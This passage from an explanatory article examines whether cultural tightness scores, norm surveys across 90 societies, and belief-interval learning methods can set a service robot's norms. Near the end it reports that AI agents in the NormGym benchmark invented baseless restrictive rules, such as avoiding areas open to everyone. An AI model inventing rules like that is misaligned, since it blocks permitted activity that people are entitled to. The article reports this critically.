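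Qin and colleagues then rescaled the averages so that the typical state scores 3 and each additional point is one standard deviation. Utah has the highest score, 5.36, and Maryland the lowest, 1.27. On the original six-point scale, these are about 4.3 and 3.5. On average, people in Maryland saw almost no difference between the sexes, while people in Utah leaned towards agreeing that women face stricter norms.

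| State | Tightness index, 2014 | Gender bias, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 78.9 | 4.97 |
| Kansas | 60.4 | 2.58 |
| Delaware | 51.0 | 1.79 |
| Utah | 49.7 | 5.36 |
| California | 27.4 | 2.65 |

Across all 50 states, the two measures correlate at 0.60. This modestly supports the index, because a score built from laws and statistics partly predicts how residents perceive norms. But there are large exceptions. Delaware and Utah are almost equally tight on the index but near opposite ends of the range for gender bias. The bias is larger in more religious and more conservative states, and smaller in states that rank higher for women's equality (a correlation of −0.62).

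Even within a state, people disagree a great deal about this (the intraclass correlation is only 0.05), but the state averages are reliable (0.94).

A robot that learned norms from how people react to each other's behaviour could pick up this double standard. If staff in a Utah shop rebuked women more readily than men for the same behaviour, the robot might learn to treat it as more serious when women did it. Its designer would probably want it to apply one standard to all customers, whatever the local custom.

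The study also weakens the case for setting the robot's own strictness from a regional score. The index accounts for only about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation between states in how unequally norms bind women and men, even though both groups have always lived in every state. It would probably predict even less about robots, because few residents have had to judge one and none of these surveys covered them. Hospital staff in Mississippi might hold a linen robot to the same rules as a nurse, or they might expect no more manners from it than from any other equipment. The robot's maker would have to ask them about the robot to find out.

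## The 90-society survey: does a country's score describe one setting?

A robot maker who distrusts national reputations and state laws could look instead at how people judge particular acts in particular places. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 behaviours in specific settings, such as laughing aloud in a library. We can use their data to check whether a society that is strict on average is also strict about one act in one kind of place, as a designer assumes when setting a robot from a national score.

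### How the researchers measured 150 norms

The 150 situated behaviours combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Twelve behaviours and all the situations come from the 33-nation study. The three new behaviours are resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. Using a phone in a library is probably the closest match to a robot chiming there, although people can also use phones silently.

Respondents answered between July 2023 and May 2024, nearly all of them online. Each person rated a random selection of about 33 situated behaviours on the same 1-to-6 scale used in the 33-nation study. The researchers subtracted 3.5 from every rating, so that negative numbers mean inappropriate and positive numbers mean appropriate, and averaged the results within each society. If ten people in one country rate laughing aloud in a library 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 2.5 and the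 country's norm for that situated behaviour is −1.0. The global norm is the average of the societies' norms.

The average doesn't show how much people agree. A country would also get −1.0 if seven people in ten called laughing extremely inappropriate and the other three called it extremely appropriate. A robot in the first country could be fairly confident that laughing is slightly out of place, while a robot in the second would face a serious norm that a large minority rejects. Designers who want to set the confidence *p* separately from the cost *c* therefore need the individual answers, which Eriksson and colleagues have made public.

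The figure for one situated behaviour in one society is based on 54 ratings on average, but sometimes on only one. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) split each society's respondents into two halves, compared the halves, and estimated that about a fifth of the variance between societies is sampling noise.

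The respondents were also young, with an average age of 27, and most of those who gave their status were students. The 2026 paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between averages for students alone and averages for everyone, but this is partly because students make up most of the full sample. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 respondents passed the attention checks. The main results hold when the rest are excluded, but a designer who uses a single figure for one country should probably exclude them too. As in the earlier surveys, care home residents are almost certainly missing.

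### The same ranking almost everywhere

People in all 90 societies put the situated behaviours in much the same order of appropriateness. For example, people all over the world consider listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral and appropriate on the street, according to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*. Eriksson and colleagues call the variation between societies "relatively small". In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an article about the project, they write that ratings of different behaviours within one society vary much more than ratings of one behaviour across societies.

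The supplement to *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences*, a later preprint from the same survey, lists the average disapproval of the 150 situated behaviours in each of 83 societies. These averages have a standard deviation of about 0.28 points and range from −0.44 in Finland, the most lenient society, to 1.03 in Algeria and Rwanda, the strictest. That range of about 1.5 points is smaller than the 1.9-point difference between a park and a library in the older American data. The two surveys used slightly different lists of behaviours, but a robot apparently faces a bigger change in norms when it moves from a library to a park than when it moves from Finland to Algeria.

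This makes the global norm for a behaviour in a given situation a good neutral guess for designers. A national score is worth using only if it improves on that guess.

A robot might also learn which behaviours are acceptable by counting how often people do them. Across the 150 situated behaviours, respondents tended to rate the ones they thought common as more appropriate (a correlation of 0.84). Seeing many readers use their phones is therefore some evidence that phones are acceptable. But respondents only estimated how common the behaviours were. A robot's own behaviour is also uncommon almost everywhere, and Eriksson and colleagues found that people in more individualistic societies judge uncommon behaviours more harshly. If this extends to machines, people in a society like Sweden might judge a chiming robot more harshly than the country's generally permissive norms would suggest.

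### Kissing on a bus and laughing in a library

The remaining differences between societies follow a pattern that complicates using one strictness setting per country. Eriksson and colleagues scored each society on what they call individualistic morality, using nine dilemmas, such as whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies score high if people put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores run from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

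The researchers also asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. People across the world gave similar answers, agreeing, for instance, that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate. But societies differ in how much weight they give to each problem.

For each additional point of individualistic morality, the average rating rises by 0.28, so more individualistic societies are more permissive overall. The increase is larger by 0.04 for behaviours that are one standard deviation more vulgar than average. It is smaller by 0.09 for behaviours that are one standard deviation more inconsiderate in general, by 0.10 for those that are more inconsiderate in that particular situation, and by 0.07 for those that make less sense there. (The paper does not spell out the standard-deviation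 units, but its standardised coefficients imply them.)

Eriksson and colleagues publish the ratings of single situated behaviours as shades of colour, but the coefficients allow a rough calculation for two of them. Kissing is a little over two standard deviations above the average behaviour in vulgarity, judging by figures in the 2026 paper. Suppose that laughing aloud in a library is two standard deviations above average in how inconsiderate it is there, and that both acts are otherwise average. Ethiopia and Sweden are 3.2 points apart in individualistic morality, so the model predicts these differences:

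| Situated behaviour | Increase per point of individualistic morality | Predicted difference, Sweden minus Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 150 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Kissing on a bus | 0.28 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.36 | 1.15 |
| Laughing aloud in a library | 0.28 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.26 |

If a robot maker tuned a robot in Ethiopia and then made it 0.90 points more lenient about everything for Sweden, the robot would be about a quarter of a point too strict about kissing on a bus and nearly two-thirds of a point too lenient about laughing in a library. These estimates come from a model's trends, not the two countries' actual ratings, and individualistic morality accounts for only 57% of the variation in how permissive societies are overall. But the library error would be worth avoiding, because it would be more than twice the standard deviation between countries.

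In this example Sweden is still slightly more lenient than Ethiopia about laughing in the library. The order reverses only for acts that people find very inconsiderate. If an act is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures of inconsiderateness, the terms roughly cancel (0.28 − 0.135 − 0.15 ≈ 0), and beyond that point the more individualistic society is stricter. Reversals do occur in the survey, where societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park.

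A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Eriksson, Hazin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-specific tightness*, asked why people see Sweden as relatively tight even though Swedes are very permissive about sex and gender roles. They compared perceptions of Sweden and the United States in six other domains. Sweden was perceived as tighter in two of them: how people may talk about other groups, and considerate behaviour in public.

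The norms that matter to a library robot are mostly of this second kind. Nobody is likely to find a chime vulgar, but many readers could find it inconsiderate, and people who have to step around a robot parked in an aisle could find that inconsiderate too. So a country's general leniency is a poor guide to the norms the robot most needs help with. Whether an act is inconsiderate also depends heavily on where it happens. Eriksson and colleagues calculated that the behaviour alone leaves 60% of the variation in inconsiderateness unexplained, compared with 9% for vulgarity. Kissing seems about as vulgar on a bus as in a park, but a chime that is helpful in the entrance hall may be a nuisance in the reading room.

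### From a country to one library

The kissing and laughing example illustrates a general problem. An average can be correct without matching any of the ratings that went into it. Suppose people in one country rate talking on a bus at +1 and talking in a library at −1, while people in another rate both at 0. Both countries average 0, but a robot tuned for the second would be too quiet on the first country's buses and too loud in its libraries.

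It helps to write the norm that the robot needs as a sum:

norm in this library = global norm for the act in libraries + the country's general leniency + the country's particular attitude to this act in libraries + this library's difference from others in the country.

The 90-society survey supplies the global norm for its 150 situated behaviours, and a national average supplies the general leniency. Using a national average for one library assumes that the last two terms are close to zero, which would be reasonable if people in lenient countries were about equally lenient towards everything and if libraries within a country were much alike. The survey gives evidence against the first assumption. It can't test the second, because respondents rated "the library" in general, so a university library and a branch library with a children's corner got the same answer. Nobody seems to have measured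 the difference, as with New Orleans and the rest of Louisiana.

The inference works better when the average covers norms of the same type. A designer who wants to know about chimes could average a country's ratings for laughing, singing and using a phone in libraries, at the movies and on buses, and leave out kissing and flirting. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a formal model that predicts each norm from how much concern a behaviour evokes, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive the society is to that type. The model accounts for 88% of the variance in the 150 norms across 90 societies.

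Most of the variance is between situated behaviours, which people rank similarly everywhere, so a model that gave all countries the same norms would already score well. The 88% therefore doesn't show that a robot could work out any local norm from a few facts about a country. It also doesn't show how well the model predicts the difference between Singapore and the Netherlands on one act, and no version of the model covers the difference between two libraries in the same city.

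A robot maker might prefer to ask a language model, but the four tested in the 2026 paper were poor at estimating how societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the average rating of every situated behaviour in every society. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as those in the survey. For a typical situated behaviour, the estimates correlated with the survey's national averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5's correlation was highest for kissing (0.62), low for laughing aloud (0.28) and close to zero for talking (0.07).

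When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Newer models may do better. Language models have estimated everyday norms within the United States more accurately than most human participants, so their weakness seems to be in estimating how norms differ between societies. A robot could perhaps use a language model for its first guess about laughing in libraries, but it should not rely on the model to adjust that guess for Jakarta or Lagos.

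### Tight reputations and strict norms

Permissiveness in this survey differs from looseness, which researchers score from general statements about a country. Eriksson and colleagues also collected answers to the tightness statements but did not analyse them in the 2025 paper. The later preprint, *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences*, analyses them and reports that perceived tightness and average disapproval of the 150 situated behaviours correlate at only 0.10 across 83 societies.

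| Country | Tightness score, 2011 | Perceived tightness, new survey (1 to 6) | Average disapproval, new survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 3.3 | 3.79 | −0.10 |
| United States | 5.1 | 3.94 | 0.16 |
| China | 7.9 | 4.41 | 0.27 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 4.35 | 0.51 |
| Singapore | 10.4 | 4.66 | −0.05 |
| Pakistan | 12.3 | 3.90 | 0.61 |

Singapore has the highest perceived tightness of all 83 societies, but on average Singaporeans disapprove of the 150 situated behaviours only 0.05 points more than Dutch people do, on a scale that spans 5 points. This is the most direct evidence so far for the manufacturer with one library robot in each country, and it gives no reason to make the Singaporean robot generally stricter. The two countries could still differ about libraries or noise, since similar averages can hide differences in either direction.

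The correlation of 0.10 is hard to reconcile with the 0.55 correlation between tightness and situational constraint in the 33-nation study. The preprint's supplement reanalyzes the raw 2011 data for 32 societies and reports a correlation of 0.05 between perceived tightness and disapproval. The reanalysis omits the 2011 correction for response habits, which measured each answer relative to the person's own average.

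That correction may have produced part of the original correlation. Suppose two people both answer 4 to every tightness statement, but one disapproves of more behaviours and so rates them lower. If the behaviour ratings count towards each person's average, the averages might be 3.5 for the lenient person and 3.0 for the disapproving one. Subtracting these from 4 and multiplying by ten gives tightness scores of 5 and 10, although both people described their country identically. Pakistan would fit this explanation, because it had the highest corrected score in 2011 but combines strong disapproval with middling perceived tightness in the new survey.

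Raw answers have the opposite weakness. People who choose high numbers for everything will describe their country as tight and rate most behaviours as appropriate, which could hide a real link between the two. The true correlation may therefore lie between 0.05 and 0.55.

The two measures also have different correlates. According to the preprint, disapproval is higher in societies with a history of threats and lower in liberal democracies. Perceived tightness is higher in densely populated societies and correlates with fewer COVID-19 deaths, fewer homicides and less obesity. Countries with more disapproval had more pandemic deaths. The contrast suggests that the tightness statements capture something about how orderly people find their society, and perhaps how reliably they coordinate. This might help a designer predict whether visitors will keep to a queue or clear a path for the robot.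 The ratings of actual behaviours are a better source for estimating the cost of a breach, *c*.

Sweden and Brazil show how far the measures can diverge. Sweden scores 4.37 for perceived tightness and −0.14 for disapproval, while Brazil scores 3.57 and 0.51. Sweden is perceived as much tighter, but Brazilians disapprove more of the average act. A robot with one strictness setting would be stricter in Sweden if the setting were based on perceived tightness, but stricter in Brazil if it were based on disapproval.

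### Twenty years of change

Eriksson and colleagues could compare ratings of 12 behaviours in 10 situations with those from 2000 to 2003. In their main comparison, of 22 societies, ratings rose overall by only 0.03 points after adjustment for respondents' age and gender. Ratings of some individual behaviours changed much more.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
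|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Laughing aloud | −0.19 | 9 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

The change for crying is twice the standard deviation across countries in average disapproval. A companion robot that used the old ratings to decide when crying broke a norm would be out of date in all 22 societies, even though the overall averages still look much the same. No single correction would work for laughing aloud, because ratings rose in nine societies even though the average fell.

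Headphones may be the most instructive case for robots, since norms about a device can shift as people get used to it. If chimes and moving machines become as ordinary as headphones, readers may come to mind them less. But *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) found that Americans rated behaviours that tend to be loud, aggressive or take up space as less acceptable than they had about 50 years earlier. A robot that chimes as it rolls through a reading room is loud and takes up space, so readers may instead become less tolerant of it.

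Eriksson and colleagues predicted from their theory that the world would become more individualistic, and therefore stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and more relaxed about vulgar behaviour. Norms about generally inconsiderate behaviour did become stricter, but so did norms about vulgar behaviour. With only two surveys 20 years apart, we also can't tell whether the changes were gradual or recent. A designer who has ratings from 2003 and a plausible theory of cultural change should therefore still ask people again.

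## Library and jogging scenes: how a robot learns the norms of one setting

If a designer asks local people about particular acts, the robot needs a way to store the answers and track how far to trust them. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. They showed people photographs of everyday scenes, asked what is acceptable in each, and wrote an algorithm that learns each scene's norms from the answers. The method doesn't use tightness, so it is a useful baseline for checking what a tightness score could add.

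### What people accept in a library

In the first experiment, 100 online workers each looked at four of eight photographs, which included a library, a jogging path, a beach and a restaurant. They had 60 seconds per photograph to type whatever came to mind. Some listed what people may do there, and others listed what people may not do or are supposed to do. Among those who listed permissions for the library, 84% mentioned reading and 68% mentioned studying, but only 32% mentioned being quiet. Of the seven most common permissions for each scene, 56 in all, only 5 appeared in more than one scene.

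In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions per picture. Seven came from the scene's own list of typical actions, and seven were borrowed from other scenes' lists. The library's borrowed actions included running, from the jogging path, and talking, from the restaurant. People who judged whether the actions were permitted accepted 97.2% of the typical ones and 66.1% of the borrowed ones. The figures were 99% and 43% for the library, and 99% and 75% for the jogging path.

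When researchers asked people to list what one may do in a library, only a third mentioned being quiet, but almost everyone accepted the library's typical actions when the researchers named them. A designer should therefore ask readers directly about chimes instead of asking them to list the library's rules.

The 43% average also combines very different acceptance rates for individual behaviors. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, a companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, reports that 96% of respondents accepted listening in the library and 91% accepted walking, but only 42% accepted talking. A robot that knew only the average could not have predicted the high rates for listening and walking.

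These figures are for permissions, whereas a rule against chimes is a prohibition. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) compared prohibitions with prescriptions, which are norms about what people should do. They looked at the ten most common of each for the same eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. People also took longer to recognise prohibitions and agreed less about them. A library robot could perhaps borrow some prohibitions from other settings as a first guess, but its designer shouldn't expect 97% of readers to agree about chimes.

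### A context, a type and an interval

Sarathy and colleagues describe each norm by its context, an action, a deontic type (whether the action is required, forbidden or permitted) and a belief interval. The belief interval is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 that shows how far the evidence supports the norm and how much remains unknown. It comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for reasoning from incomplete evidence.

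The lower number is the share of the evidence in favour of the norm. The upper number is 1 minus the share against it. The gap between them is the share that the robot still lacks. The researchers illustrate this with some invented library norms:

| Norm in a library | Belief interval | In favour | Against | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is required | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
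| Talking is required | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Sarathy and colleagues call the interval for "talking is required" tight and the one for "talking is forbidden" wider, but both are 0.3 wide. The robot has the same amount of evidence about each, but the evidence on "talking is required" is consistent, while the evidence on "talking is forbidden" is mixed.

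### How the interval changes as answers arrive

Suppose the library robot has to learn whether readers accept chimes in the reading room. Before anyone answers, the interval for "chiming is permitted" is [0, 1]. Each answer then moves both ends of the interval towards 1 for a yes, or towards 0 for a no:

new end = (1 − *w*) × old end + *w* × answer

The designer chooses *w*, the weight of each new answer. Here the robot trusts every respondent fully, which is the simplest case. The format also lets a designer give a librarian or a sign more weight than a visitor.

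With *w* = 0.2 and five readers, one of whom accepts chimes, the interval changes like this:

| Answer | Interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 0.50 | 1 |
| No | [0, 0.80] | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| No | [0, 0.64] | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Yes | [0.20, 0.71] | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| No | [0.16, 0.57] | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| No | [0.13, 0.46] | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The centre moves towards the share of people who say yes. It started at 0.50, and five answers are too few to bring it down to the true share of 0.20.

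The interval's width shrinks by a fifth with every answer, even when the yes contradicts the two answers before it. The width therefore reflects how many people have answered, not how much they agree. The same number of answers would produce equally wide intervals whether readers were divided or unanimous, though the centres would differ.

The order of the answers also matters, because recent answers count for more. If the one yes had come last, the final interval would be [0.20, 0.53]. This weighting helps if norms are changing, but it skews the interval if the last reader is unusual. Sarathy and colleagues also ran the algorithm over the same answers repeatedly in random order, which evens out the effect of order.

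They tested the algorithm on 30 people's answers about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four actions were the same in both, including running, which people accepted on the path but not in the library. The algorithm learned separate values for the two scenes, and its intervals closed in on the shares of people who had said yes. The companion paper gives the final intervals from a similar test with a library and a boardroom:

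| Permission | Share who said yes | Learned interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No answers | [0, 1] | 0.50 | 1 |

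The table doesn't support the explanation, given in both papers, that the remaining uncertainty comes from imperfect agreement among the respondents. The interval is as wide for reading, which everyone accepted, as for talking, which divided people. Thirty answers weighted at 1/30 each would produce almost exactly these widths, and would also explain why the centre for reading is only 0.82 despite unanimous answers. A designer can recover the true share by dividing the interval's lower bound by 1 minus its width. For talking, this gives 0.27 / 0.63, or 43%.

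These results assume that the robot knows which room it is in. The companion paper also simulated an agent that was unsure of this near the boardroom door, so it counted what it observed there towards both rooms. The agent's final interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the interval in the table but excludes the true value of 0.42. A robot that confused the entrance hall with the reading room could likewise become more confident but less accurate.

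### The missing second number

The interval does not measure how serious a breach is. Suppose nine in ten readers consider chimes out of place, and nine in ten think the same about photographing strangers. The robot would learn similar intervals for both, although most readers would presumably forgive a chime sooner than a photograph. The interval would therefore help the robot set its confidence *p* but not the cost *c*.

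In 2019, Malle and colleagues included this second number in their requirements for norm competence. They said a robot should estimate prevalence (how many people comply) separately from demand (how strongly people insist that others comply). Demand is close to what we have called norm strength. The robot also needs to recognise its context, and when two norms conflict, it should break the one with the weaker demand. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a later system that keeps evidence of how people evaluate an action separate from evidence of how common it is.

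In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle tested whether people share a scale for norm strength. Participants ranked or rated words for prohibitions, such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden", or for prescriptions, such as "suggested" and "required". He measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between words rather than between people.

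| Study | People recruited | Task | Agreement on prohibitions | Agreement on prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Rank 23 words | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 400 | Rate 10 to 13 words from 1 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 202 | Rate 12 or 13 words from 1 to 11 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 201 | Rank and then rate 8 words | 0.54 to 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

Malle reports the fourth study's agreement only as a range across both kinds of norm and both tasks. Agreement is higher without the few participants whose answers ran against everyone else's. In the first study, for example, excluding them raises agreement on prohibitions from 0.59 to 0.79. People ordered the words almost identically whether they ranked or rated them (a correlation of 0.98 between the first two studies). The final scale for prohibitions has five steps, shown here with their average ratings out of 11: "frowned upon" (4.25), "objectionable"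 (5.89), "unacceptable" (7.31), "barred" (9.47) and "forbidden" (10.58).

A designer could use this scale by asking readers whether a chime is acceptable and, if not, which of the five words fits best. The first answer would update the interval and the second would give the norm's strength. But the studies show only that English speakers agree about the words. They might still disagree about which word fits a chime, and a Dutch or Malay version would need its own test.

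Malle also notes that the steps may not be evenly spaced, so a robot shouldn't treat a forbidden act as two and a half times as bad as one people frown upon. The designer still has to turn the words into numerical penalties, perhaps by asking how many undelivered books would be as bad as one chime.

### Pepper asks one person

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used belief intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten rooms on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper filmed each room and guessed its type, and was right eight times out of ten. In each room, it then asked an experimenter up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things like talk loudly, talk quietly or walk around. They chose the limit of three arbitrarily, because they thought more questions would annoy people.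 The questions took about ten seconds.

A robot with a single respondent cannot find out whether people disagree. Pepper's first answer about an action set the interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1], which is complete certainty, whereas one answer in the reading-room example would have given [0, 0.8] or [0.2, 1]. If a fifth of readers accept chimes, a robot that sets its intervals Pepper's way and asks one reader at random has a one in five chance of becoming certain of the minority view. The experimenter, who was not a local informant, based the answers on the two papers by Sarathy and colleagues, so Pepper's norms for a Pennsylvania campus came partly from online workers looking at photographs.

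Pepper also merged the rules of the two libraries. The experimenter told Pepper that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second. Pepper stored a single norm for all libraries, with an interval of [0, 0.5], so two clear local rules became one unclear general rule. A robot that returns to the same building should store its norms under that building and use the general category only for places it has never visited.

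In Pepper's system, the second answer widened the interval from 0 to 0.5 because it conflicted with the first. In the algorithm by Sarathy and colleagues, a conflicting answer narrows the interval, as any other answer does. A designer who combines data from two such systems has to check what the interval's width means in each. Ayub and Wagner left how Pepper should act on its norms to future work.

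### Learning from breaches

A robot could learn norms by watching people instead of bothering them with questions. But prohibitions are hard to learn this way because, as Malle and colleagues pointed out in 2019, there is usually nothing to see when people obey them. A reading room may be quiet because phone chimes are prohibited or because nobody's phone happened to ring. Disapproval is more informative, but people express it less often in societies where most people comply. If most people comply in tight societies, a robot there would see fewer breaches, although each might draw a stronger reaction.

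*NormGym* tests how well AI agents learn from this kind of evidence. Its 50 hidden norms are arbitrary, such as leaving only by the left door, so the agents can't know them in advance. A newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and everyone can see a red X on any agent that breaks it. After that, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a breach in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so it mostly struggled to learn the norm, not to follow it. The best human participants reached 88%.

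The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke a norm themselves, less after other agents broke one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but revised the belief only after one of its own moves was penalized. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with evidence from their own moves, so watching was evidently useful.

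To learn this way, the robot has to breach norms, and each breach in *NormGym* loses it 20 points. Each of the two goals earns 10, so one breach cancels the reward for reaching both. In a care home, the robot might have to wake several residents before it learned to be quiet at night. Where people punish breaches more harshly, each mistake would have worse consequences for the robot, and the staff might switch it off before it had learned enough.

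The models also produced rules that had no basis in the actual norm. These made up 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs and included avoiding areas that were open to everyone. A library robot with beliefs like these would be too strict even before anyone adjusted it for cultural tightness.

Training a small model on some of the norms raised its score on new norms of the same kinds from 0% to only 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. *Reading the Room* (2026) found a similar weakness in a community of debating agents, where newcomers that relied on memory alone consistently failed to learn unfamiliar norms.

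Newer models may do better, but real settings are harder in some ways, since people don't mark every breach with a red X. For now it seems safer to start a robot with norms from a local survey. Malle and colleagues proposed in 2020 that local people should then correct the robot's plans in a text-based game or virtual reality, where its mistakes harm nobody. They had not yet fully tested the idea.

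### Where a tightness score could enter

A designer could use the score to set the starting belief. In a tight country, the interval for "chiming is permitted" might start at [0, 0.6] instead of [0, 1]. In the example with *w* = 0.2, the starting values would still make up 33% of the belief after five answers but only 11% after ten, so a bad guess would mainly affect the robot's first few days.

The designer should keep the starting interval wide, because in this algorithm answers can shift an interval but never widen it. A robot that started at [0.2, 0.2] would report complete certainty no matter how many readers contradicted it. The 90-society survey also gives little reason to start lower in Singapore than in the Netherlands. Its global norm for using a phone in a library would probably be a better starting point.

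The score could instead increase the penalty for breaking a norm. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that finds broken glass. Leaving the glass for even one time step has an expected penalty of 5,001, almost all of it for the risk of injuring a person. Vacuuming it up has a penalty of 200 for damage to the robot, so the robot vacuums. If a designer doubled every penalty for a tight country, the penalties would be 10,002 and 400, and the robot would still vacuum. Multiplying every penalty by the same number changes behaviour only when the robot weighs a norm against something that isn't multiplied, such as finishing its delivery on time.

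Higher penalties also do little good if the robot doesn't know the norms. *NormGym* trained simpler programs by trial and error, with and without penalties for breaking norms and for collisions. Without penalties, one type of program completed all of its tasks in a familiar layout, but only 6.7% of them without breaking the norm. With penalties, it completed 8.0% without breaking the norm, but its overall success rate fell to 10.7%, and it spent more than half of its steps waiting. A library robot with a high *c* and a poor list of norms might also wait in the aisle without delivering anything.

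Finally, the score could affect when the robot stops asking. A robot that stopped once its interval was narrow enough would need the same number of answers everywhere, because the width shrinks at the same rate whatever people say. To follow the proposal to survey fewer people in tight places such as Singapore, the designer would have to raise *w* there, on the assumption that the next reader will probably agree with the last.

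It would make more sense for the robot to stop asking when every value in the interval leads to the same decision. In the opening example, the robot should stay silent if it is more than 25% sure that a rule against chimes applies, or more than 10% sure if a breach is more serious. With *w* = 0.2, two noes in a row would be enough to keep it silent at the 25% threshold, and one would be enough at 10%. To chime safely, it would need seven yeses in a row at 25% and eleven at 10%. If people in tight places do mind breaches more, a robot there might have to ask more readers before it could chime.

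## Household robots in China and the United States: what people ask of robots and forgive in them

None of the national surveys included a question about what a robot should do, so they can't show whether people hold machines to the rules they apply to one another. Li and colleagues asked people in China and the United States about a household robot that faces conflicting norms. For example, if a fire breaks out while the owner is in the bathroom, the robot can enter immediately or knock first.

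The researchers recruited participants online and kept 435 from China and 301 from the United States after discarding careless and unfinished answers. The Chinese participants averaged 31 years old, and nearly two-thirds were women. The Americans averaged 41, with about as many men as women. Everyone read 15 scenarios and rated two or three possible actions in each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The actions represented ten norms, including safety, privacy, honesty, loyalty to the owner, consideration for people's feelings and obedience to social rules. The researchers varied details at random, so some participants read about a fire and others about a burst pipe.

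China scored 7.9 for tightness in the 33-nation study and the United States 5.1. Li and colleagues wrote that tightness can be used to predict norm compliance, but they did not state any such predictions as formal hypotheses or measure how tight their participants' surroundings were. They used tightness afterwards to interpret the results. The most natural prediction is that Chinese participants will care more than Americans about the robot following social rules.

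The researchers published results for six of the scenarios. For five of them, they gave these average ratings by country:

| Scenario | What the robot could do | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep to the right, as the rule says | 3.34 | 2.65 |
| | Move aside to accommodate the person | 4.64 | 5.61 |
| An emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Barge in | 4.56 | 5.35 |
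| | Knock first | 4.79 | 4.32 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Do nothing, out of table manners | 4.21 | 1.66 |
| | Interrupt and tell everyone | 3.56 | 4.49 |
| Someone asks for an opinion on an outfit | Answer honestly | 4.69 | 5.40 |
| | Answer tactfully | 5.14 | 3.94 |
| The robot lacks payment details for groceries | Ask the owner | 5.35 | 5.97 |
| | Look in the purchase history | 4.47 | 3.72 |

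### Which predictions held

The prediction holds in the first three scenarios. Chinese participants gave higher ratings to keeping right, knocking and observing table manners. Li and colleagues concluded that a robot for Chinese users should treat norms like those in the hallway and bathroom scenarios as stronger, and breaches of them as more serious.

In the hallway, however, both groups wanted the robot to give way. The average Chinese rating for keeping right was higher than the American one but still below the scale's midpoint of 4. A robot made so strict for China that it kept right instead of giving way to an elderly person would displease people in both countries.

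The hallway difference may also come from how people use rating scales. For seven of the ten actions in the table, the Chinese average is closer to the midpoint than the American one. If Chinese participants tended to choose moderate answers, they would give higher ratings than Americans to an unpopular action, such as keeping right, and lower ratings to a popular one, such as moving aside, as they did in the hallway. The bathroom result is harder to explain this way because the two groups ranked the actions in opposite orders.

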